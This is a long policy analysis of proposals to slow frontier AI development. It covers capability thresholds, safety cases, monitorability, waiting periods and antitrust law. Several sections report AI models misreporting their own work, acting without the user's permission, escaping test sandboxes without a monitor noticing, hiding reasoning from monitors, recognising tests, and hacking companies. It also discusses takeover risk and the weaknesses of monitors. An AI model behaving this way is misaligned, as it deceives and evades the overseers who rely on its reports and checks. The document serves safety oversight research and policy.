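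The standard of proof is also missing. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. "A strong case" could mean that the system is more likely than not to stay under control, or that the chance of losing control is below one in a million.

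Altman and Brockman also don't say who would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, or what the penalty would be if they weren't. OpenAI was more specific about the judge in 2023. *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It also suggested that the leading developers might agree on a maximum yearly growth rate for AI capability. If there is no judge, a company can go ahead whenever it thinks its own safeguards are adequate, and it has little to lose by being wrong if there is no penalty.

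### One existing threshold, from trigger to release

Existing company safety frameworks set capability thresholds as if-then rules. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on Responsible Scaling Policies, which it credits METR with introducing. Each company writes its own rules and ties them to particular dangers, such as biological weapons. The rules let a developer make a model as capable as it likes, provided it has the required safeguards. Under the November proposal, developers would use common thresholds based on general capability, and the limit relative to people would also apply.

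OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which contributed to its slowdown in August, shows how an if-then rule works in practice. On 7 August, the company had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached this threshold, but it acted without waiting for proof. This was sensible because a dangerous model could do harm while testers were still checking.

OpenAI said it had required its strictest security for all work with Astra, kept many jobs paused until they met the new standard, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. In the system it described, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff get an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30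 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI set a vaguer standard for starting the large training run it had put on hold. It wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs but did not say how much would be enough.

The company makes the decision itself, and outsiders have no vote. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

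In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical for cybersecurity, according to its safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Less than four months earlier, it had paused work because one model might be Critical. The releases didn't necessarily break a promise, because an if-then rule is supposed to allow a model past a threshold once the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI had not published a standard in August that outsiders could have held it to in November.

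OpenAI sometimes rejects its own models. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission.

### Safety cases

A safety case would make such decisions easier to examine. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes one as an organised argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the method comes from older safety-critical industries. The developer breaks one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A critic can then challenge a specific step instead of arguing about whether the company seems careful.

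For example, Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that Apollo will assess. The table adds the kind of evidence each claim needs and one way it could be wrong.

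| Claim | Evidence needed | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records of changes made during training | A badly designed task rewarded subversion and nobody noticed |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Results of attempts to provoke it | The model recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records | The monitors missed it |
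| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Experiments with monitors | The model can plan without writing its plan down |

The claims depend on each other. A clean record in internal use proves little unless the monitors would have noticed subversion. So if models become harder to monitor, the whole case gets weaker, even if nothing else about them changes.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. One difficulty is that each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour nobody has seen before, whereas aircraft engineers know a great deal about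 how a wing can fail.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not how a company or its customers use the finished model. They also don't cover pretraining, the stage at which Pachocki wants to measure the first limit. A company that writes its own safety case also has an interest in the conclusion. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to red-team these cases (deliberately look for flaws in them) by the time anyone first uses the models.

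### Why OpenAI wants monitorability first

People can examine a model's actions, outputs and any other available evidence to tell what it is doing, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

Much of this evidence comes from chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. A model that writes down its intention to cheat, to use OpenAI's example, is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called such monitoring a new opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. As late as March 2026, OpenAI reported a reassuring finding in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

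By November the outlook for chain-of-thought monitoring was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined two abilities that make monitoring harder. One is solving problems without writing out the reasoning, which improves as perplexity falls. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which can improve with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated text. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

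According to the study, stronger pretraining and heavier reinforcement learning can both make models harder to monitor. This complicates the dispute between Pachocki, who worries most about stronger pretraining, and Kaplan, who fears companies would switch to heavier reinforcement learning. It also explains why OpenAI wants to start with monitorability. If monitorability gets worse with each generation, developers who wait will find the condition harder to meet.

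AISI reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) describes the test results. Recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any steps. They are also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. In simulations with weak protection, they more often escaped from a closed test environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions.

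The monitors still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. AISI also had no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use without being told to. The tests therefore show that models are getting better at avoiding monitors, but provide much less evidence of how often they do it.

OpenAI's own products follow the trend. The company found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month it proposed monitorability as the industry's first condition.

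#### Can stronger monitors make up for it?

The stronger monitoring models Kaplan proposes could partly compensate for the decline. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he expects them to help with specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation. These leave traces in a model's actions, so a good monitor may catch them even if the written reasoning is useless.

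Even a stronger monitor can miss more violations when it has more to read. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a British simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the older GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed about a fifth of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and about half when it also read the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not explain why, but the reasoning may have contained plausible excuses. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which is a good reason to use monitors from more than one company.

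Developers might also be able to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has none to learn to fool. The method helped with all three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing it. This early work suggests that the decline in monitorability isn't inevitable.

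### Models that recognise a test

Every pass mark is based on the assumption that a model behaves in the test roughly as it will in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the usual fear that a model will appear cooperative in testing and then misbehave once people rely on it.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 80% of test tasks, so evaluators see misbehaviour in 20% × 5% = 1% of them. In real use it suspects a test in only 10% of tasks, so it misbehaves in 90% × 5% = 4.5% of them. If the rule allows misbehaviour in up to 2% of test tasks, the model passes, although its rate in real use is more than twice that limit.

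In the best recent evidence, models did worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% in real use. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

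The likely reason is that the models guessed wrong about what the researchers were testing. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The sample was small, at six models, and the researchers could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

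OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Such a test can help a company choose between two models, but a threshold requires more than a ranking because the better model may still be unsafe. An error of 10 to 37 points is also far too large for a strict pass mark.

OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking further progress if the rate reaches a set level. This would help if models always wrote down their suspicions, but Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra was already often aware of tests without writing it down. A low rate could therefore mean that the tests are realistic or that the model doesn't write down its suspicions. The limit also gives developers a reason to prefer models that don't write them down.

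### What a checkable milestone would have to specify

Pachocki's example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, is too vague to settle a dispute, because two companies could disagree about whether a new method counts. A milestone that outsiders could check would have to specify at least:

1. Which behaviour the monitor must catch, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with a test, and how difficult the staged attempts are. AISI's results for simple and complicated escapes were very different.
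2. Which monitor to use, and whether it sees the model's actions, its written reasoning, its internal activity or all of these.
3. The largest share of attempts the monitor may miss and the largest share of harmless actions it may flag. A monitor that flags everything misses nothing, but at a million actions a day even a 0.1% false-alarm rate means 1,000 false alarms for someone to check.
4. The number of attempts. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attempts of that kind. To show that it misses fewer than 0.1%, they would need about 3,000.
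5. How to allow for models that recognise tests, for instance by comparing the results with records of real use.
6. Who stages the attempts, keeps them secret beforehand and rules on the result.

There may soon be draft standards to work from. AISI plans to publish proposed voluntary standards on monitoring within weeks, Inc. Russia reports, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

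The milestone also needs an expiry date. Otherwise, the industry could invent a better monitor once and treat the milestone as met, even though the same monitor may fail on the next model. OpenAI itself says evidence that was good enough for one generation may not be for the next. Each new model would therefore have to pass before its developer could take it beyond the limit, and an existing model would have to pass again after any training that might change how it reasons.

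## How would a waiting period slow AI that builds AI?

A waiting period depends mostly on dates rather than on the difficult measurements that capability ceilings and safety cases require. During the wait, the company can still sell its new model, while human researchers and older models continue building the next one.

### The feedback loop

A developer uses its current model to write training code, run experiments and fix what breaks. If this produces a better model sooner, that model takes over the work, and the next one may arrive sooner still. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says models cannot yet build their successors without people but may be "capable of it in the near future".

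An experiment that Anthropic published in April shows how much AI research AI can already do. The company asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

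Amodei compares a waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms, and the rods absorb some of these neutrons so that the reaction continues without running away. The comparison fits his aim but not the mechanism, because control rods reduce how much each generation of neutrons adds to the next, whereas a waiting period delays a new model's use without making the model less useful. Delayed neutrons are a closer match. They are a small share of a reactor's neutrons, under 1% in ordinary uranium fuel, and they emerge seconds late, which slows the reaction enough for operators to control it.

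Some researchers doubt that AI development could run away. "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, adding that he saw no cause for concern. An earlier talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, lists several things that could slow progress: software innovations get harder to find, each new model takes time to train from scratch, and experiments need expensive computing. It concludes that none of these is decisive.

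### Claude's share of the research

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved.

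More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The ratings are necessarily rough. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, compiled from a literature review and brainstorming, and calls the list a "best first attempt". A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be measurement error alone, but the exact figure is uncertain.

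A 26% share of the work also doesn't mean research is 26% faster. Suppose a project takes 120 days and Claude learns to do 26% of it ten times as fast. The project would still take about 92 days, because the rest goes at its old speed. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is a better guide to the pace of research, though it too is uncertain.

### From 14 days to nine months

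On 30 November Amodei announced a trial waiting period at Anthropic and proposed a longer one for the whole industry. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, had suggested a much longer wait in August. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

| Version | Length | Models it covers | What it bars |
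|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days from the end of training | Anthropic models that advance the frontier | Research to make later models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | About 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Frontier models with a large gain in capability | The same |
| AI Futures Project's lag | Perhaps nine months | Any model that a frontier developer uses in AI research | All AI research, possibly with exceptions for testing, safety and monitoring |

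Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will still use the new model for safety and security research during the 14 days, once it has confirmed that the model is safe for internal use. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. That makes commercial sense, since its rivals have no waiting period. A law would impose the same delay on every company it covered.

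A company's researchers usually use a new model before its customers do. A nine-month lag would also probably let the public use it first, which the AI Futures Project thinks would give society more time to respond.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. A company has just finished a new model and starts work on the next one, which would take 120 days at the old model's speed. The old model does the work during the wait, and the new model takes over when the wait ends. If the wait lasts W days and the new model works s times as fast, the next model takes

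W + (120 − W) ÷ s days,

as long as W is less than 120. With a 14-day wait and a new model that is twice as fast, the old model does 14 days of work, and the new one does the remaining 106 days' worth in 53. The total is 67 days.

| Wait | If the new model works twice as fast | If it works ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | about 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
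| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

However fast the new model is, developing the next one takes longer than the wait, so the wait matters more as the speed-up grows. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 12% longer if the new model makes research twice as fast, but roughly doubles it if the new model makes research ten times as fast. The AI Futures Project sees this as a political advantage of its own proposed lag, because people who doubt that AI will dramatically speed up research should expect the rule to cause little delay.

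After several generations, however, a cycle can become shorter than the waiting period. If each model is twice as fast as the one before, building five more generations takes about 116 days with no wait, 148 with a 14-day wait and 263 with a 90-day wait. But in the fifth cycle under the 14-day rule, the previous model, which has already served its wait, can build the next one by itself in 7.5 days. Under the 90-day rule, even the second cycle takes only 60 days. A fixed wait slows development a good deal but doesn't stop the cycles from getting shorter, which is a reason to let an agency extend it.

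#### Overlapping projects

Companies usually start building a model's successor before the model itself is finished. Suppose the successor takes 120 days of work at the old model's pace, and 90 of those days are done when the new model is ready. If the new model works twice as fast, it would finish the remaining work in 15 days without a waiting period. With a 14-day wait, the old model would continue the work in the meantime, and finishing would take 22 days in total. With a wait of 30 days or more, the old model would finish before the new one could be used, so the new model would contribute nothing to its immediate successor.

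A company that finishes a new model every few weeks would always have one that had completed its waiting period, so research would never stop. But the company's best permitted assistant would always be somewhat out of date. If better assistants double the speed of research every year, research with an assistant that is 14 days out of date is about 3% slower than with the newest one. A 90-day lag slows research by about 16%, and a nine-month lag by about 40%. If the speed doubles every month instead, a 14-day lag slows research by about 28% and a 90-day lag by about 88%.

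At roughly the current pace, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period will hardly slow it down. The trial is more useful for finding out whether a company can keep its newest model out of one kind of work.

Other fixed delays would weaken the effect further. If a training run takes 60 of the 120 days and no assistant can shorten it, the cycle will take at least 60 days even without a rule.

### Limits on computing and on risk

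The AI Futures Project also proposes limits that do not depend on a model's age. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and people could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

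A less drastic rule would set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. To prevent companies from passing off capability work as safety work, the group would make them publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of research that its competitors could also use.

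Publication could also make safety experiments less relevant, because researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in them for fear of leaking those methods. The group would therefore start with a minimum safety share of about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the minimum once the system worked.

Even a 5% minimum is a larger demand than it seems, because it would be a share of all of a developer's computing power, including what it uses to serve customers. The 6% that Anthropic devoted to safety in July was a share of only the computing power it used for AI research and development.

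Companies could also outsource capability research. A contractor could buy access to a model as an ordinary customer, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the developer. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers.

According to the group's modelling, minimum shares slow progress most while models are still relatively weak. A nine-month lag allows faster progress at that stage but slows it more once models are highly capable. The group favours the lag on this point because it thinks time is most valuable late in the process. The group recommends choosing one of the two rules, though a company subject to the lag could also have a minimum share for safety.

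The group would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. The group acknowledges that this is enormous by the standards of aviation, where the US regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. It offers 1% as an example, based on a scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and regulation reduces that to about 40%.

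A risk limit would reward safer methods as well as slower ones. But nobody can reliably calculate the probabilities it would depend on, companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A model's age is a much cruder measure of danger, but it is harder to manipulate.

### Loopholes

A waiting period depends on training having a clear end. A company that kept training one model and updated it every week might never finish a new one. Both Anthropic's trial and Amodei's proposed law exempt small improvements, so ten updates that each add one point on a capability index could avoid the wait that a single ten-point improvement would require. To prevent this, a regulator could compare each update with the last version that completed a full wait. The AI Futures Project mentions replacing the age limit with a cap on the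 capability of models used for research, but this brings back the problem of measuring capability.

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and one from the final week may be almost as good as the finished version. If the waiting period starts when training ends and the rule ignores earlier copies, a company could use one before the wait begins. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover every copy saved from the start of training onward.

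A company may also have planned to keep the model out of general internal use while it ran safety checks. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. If such checks take two weeks anyway, a 14-day wait adds no delay.

#### Capability work and safety work

The exemption for safety research is valuable because a new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults. It is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse, since the same work can improve both safety and capability. For example, Anthropic is revising its reinforcement-learning tasks to improve alignment. Removing a badly designed task can make a model less likely to cheat, but it may also make the model better at its job.

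Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between the two kinds of work. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to draw, because most research mixes the two and the company knows far more about the research than the regulator does. The group would prefer exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to game. It also raises the possibility of exempting only safety research that the company publishes.

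In its accounts of computing power, Anthropic classifies work as capability work if it advances safety and capability equally, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Applying the same rule to the waiting period would settle some disputes, but someone would still have to judge which projects advanced both equally.

#### Who would notice a breach?

Amodei writes that an evaluator could judge whether work counts as safety research. But Tech Trenches points out that his essay does not say anyone checks the 14 days, records which jobs used the new model or publishes that record. Tech Trenches compares the trial to the written rules its author gives his own coding agents, and says one of those agents twice ignored an instruction in capital letters.

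A technical block would be more reliable than an instruction. Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, so it could let only approved safety teams use a new model until the wait ended. Embedded evaluators could check the permissions list much more easily than they could judge the purpose of every experiment.

They would also need records of what the approved teams did. Mint reports that in August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. A log from that system could show which model took each action. But the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month, so people could check only a tiny sample and would need AI to sort the rest. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to identify AI research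 in such records "with some iteration".

### Jeremy Howard's alternative

Jeremy Howard, the AI researcher and critic whom Willison quoted in June, would have only the leading company stop using its best model for frontier research. He argues that this would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard does not want to slow AI down himself, but he says a company that does, and has the best model, should start with its own research.

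If a rival used the leader's model to build a better one, the rival would have to stop using its new model for research, but the former leader could use that model to build a still better one. The two could keep overtaking each other, each time using the best available model to build its successor. The frontier would stop advancing only if no other developer could catch up with the leader.

Howard's rule would do more to spread power than to slow progress. The leader would lose the advantage of keeping its best model to itself, whereas an equal waiting period would largely preserve its lead. A leader is therefore less likely to accept Howard's rule. A company could also avoid the top rank by keeping its strongest model secret, so outsiders would have to test unreleased models. If companies release models promptly, the nine-month lag achieves part of what Howard wants, since others could use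 a new model before its maker could use it for research.

### What could people learn in 14 or 90 days?

A waiting period should give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. In two weeks they can run a large set of automated tests, try to provoke misbehaviour and compare the results with those of earlier models. They are less likely to discover problems that develop slowly or appear only when many agents work together.

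Even at a company with extensive monitoring, people can review only a little of what AI agents do. Anthropic screens agents' actions in advance and also reviews their work afterwards. Mint reports that the later review flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. At that rate, staff would examine about 100 cases in 14 days and 640 in 90 days, across all the company's agents, not only those running the new model.

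Recent investigations took longer than two weeks. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and OpenAI took two months to notice its agents' break-ins. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Gemini hacked three companies in May and that Google disclosed this in September, only after a newspaper asked. A 90-day wait would have allowed time to discover the problem at OpenAI if someone had been looking for it, but a 14-day wait probably would not have.

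More time does not help if the tests are unreliable. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its safety tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Running the same tests for another 76 days would not have shown whether it was safe.

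Real use can reveal things that tests miss, but a waiting period keeps the new model out of AI development, the work that worries Amodei most. A model that behaves well for safety researchers might behave differently when asked to improve its successor. Companies could learn more by allowing a few closely watched capability experiments during the wait, but that would add another exemption to police.

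A long enough lag could also make it safer to rely on AI for research. The AI Futures Project argues that a lag would delay the point at which a model is capable of sabotaging AI research or giving its successor its own goals. After nine months, researchers would have a long record of how the model behaved with customers, but little more than test results after 14 days.

A delay can also improve security. Anthropic says that delaying its next pretraining run helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also moved more people onto the work, so the delay alone does not explain the result.

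What happens when the wait ends matters as much as its length. Mowshowitz worries that even mandatory tests and audits may have no binding consequences. Under a purely fixed wait, a company could find worrying behaviour on day 13 and still use the model to work on its successor on day 15. Amodei would let an agency extend the period, which makes a long initial wait less necessary, but only if the agency sees the results in time and is willing to act on them.

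## How can government mediate between competing companies?

In the United States, rivals who agree to hold back their products, such as through common capability limits or shared waiting periods, risk breaking antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked the US government to mediate between developers "or at least enable" their talks. He wanted it to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

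### Why a joint slowdown can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually judge agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", which means companies can't justify them. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output normally fall into this group. A coordinated pause looks like an output restriction because companies would promise each other not to develop or release products.

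The companies could argue that courts should judge a pause under the rule of reason. In a case about college sports, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because teams can't hold a competition without agreeing on its rules. Felstead thinks a pause run by an independent auditor using objective tests could support a similar argument. The comparison is imperfect, since AI companies can make and sell models without agreeing on anything.

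Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous. A court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

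The antitrust risk depends mainly on whether companies remain free to decide what to build and when to release it. The table summarises Felstead's analysis, including the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports and safety methods | Low | Each company still makes its own commercial decisions |
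| Writing common test standards | Low | Standards bodies already get the rule of reason by law |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Low to moderate | A rival could work out a company's commercial plans |
| Pausing alone under public pressure | Low | The companies have no agreement |
| Signing up separately with one auditor, who can pause them all | Substantial | One company's failed test restricts another's output |
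| Signing a contract to pause together | High | A court may find it illegal per se |
| Pausing because a law requires it | None | Obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

Low-risk cooperation can become anticompetitive. If companies that share safety findings also tell each other their planned release dates, they make it easier to collude. An agreement not to sell the safest models below a certain price, so that every company can afford safety research, would be price fixing.

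For a pause to work, companies need clear commitments, a duty to notify each other, checks on compliance and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff suing them prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

### The lawsuit

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Their complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had also confirmed that the company had been working with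 Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, which they argue makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company deciding to slow down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

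Plaintiffs may have trouble showing what the companies agreed to do. Altman's first reply to Amodei supported pacing, but his only definite promise was about access for evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic each presented their later delays as their own decisions, and courts have held that rivals who merely behave alike haven't necessarily made an agreement. If the companies adopted Pachocki's November proposal, they would all commit to the same limits, which would give plaintiffs a much clearer agreement to challenge.

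The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the harm they can prove. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10 million subscribers pay $240 a year and a court finds that a slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5% less. The harm would be $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. The leading developers could pay that, and they may worry more about years of litigation, further class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

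### Legal remedies

An agency waiver probably wouldn't have prevented the lawsuit. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can decide not to sue a company, but they can't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. Guidance from the agencies would still help companies understand how federal enforcers see a particular kind of cooperation.

In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones", such as one for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, but these would have been little use to the leading AI developers. Felstead suggests new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into possible new guidelines, and several respondents asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI companies.

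A 2014 policy statement could serve as a model. In it, the agencies explained that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of AI development, the capabilities of their models or release dates.

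Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan. The department can say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to say either. Even the most favourable answer describes only the department's present intention. Felstead suggested in 2025 that companies might not have asked because they feared getting no clear answer and attracting an investigation.

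Congress could offer stronger protection by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The Act requires courts to judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies can limit damages to the actual harm. In the example, they would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. However, the Act doesn't protect agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, last a limited time and are open to review.

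Another option is a full exemption for sharing information about risks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one based on a 2015 cybersecurity law. It would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. This wording clearly covers incident reports, but it is much less clear whether a promise to stop training counts as assistance.

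The Defense Production Act already lets the president invite companies to make voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence, and it gives them an antitrust defence for what they do under those agreements. This may be the existing law that comes closest to what Amodei wants. The difficulty would be showing that slowing AI down helps national defence, when the administration thinks the opposite.

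The simplest legal option would be for the government to set the limit itself. Felstead calls a statutory duty to stop at specified capability thresholds the cleanest solution, though also the least likely in the near term. The companies would no longer need to agree on anything, so the government would act as a regulator rather than a mediator.

### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

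*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. The waiver in Amodei's essay is much narrower.

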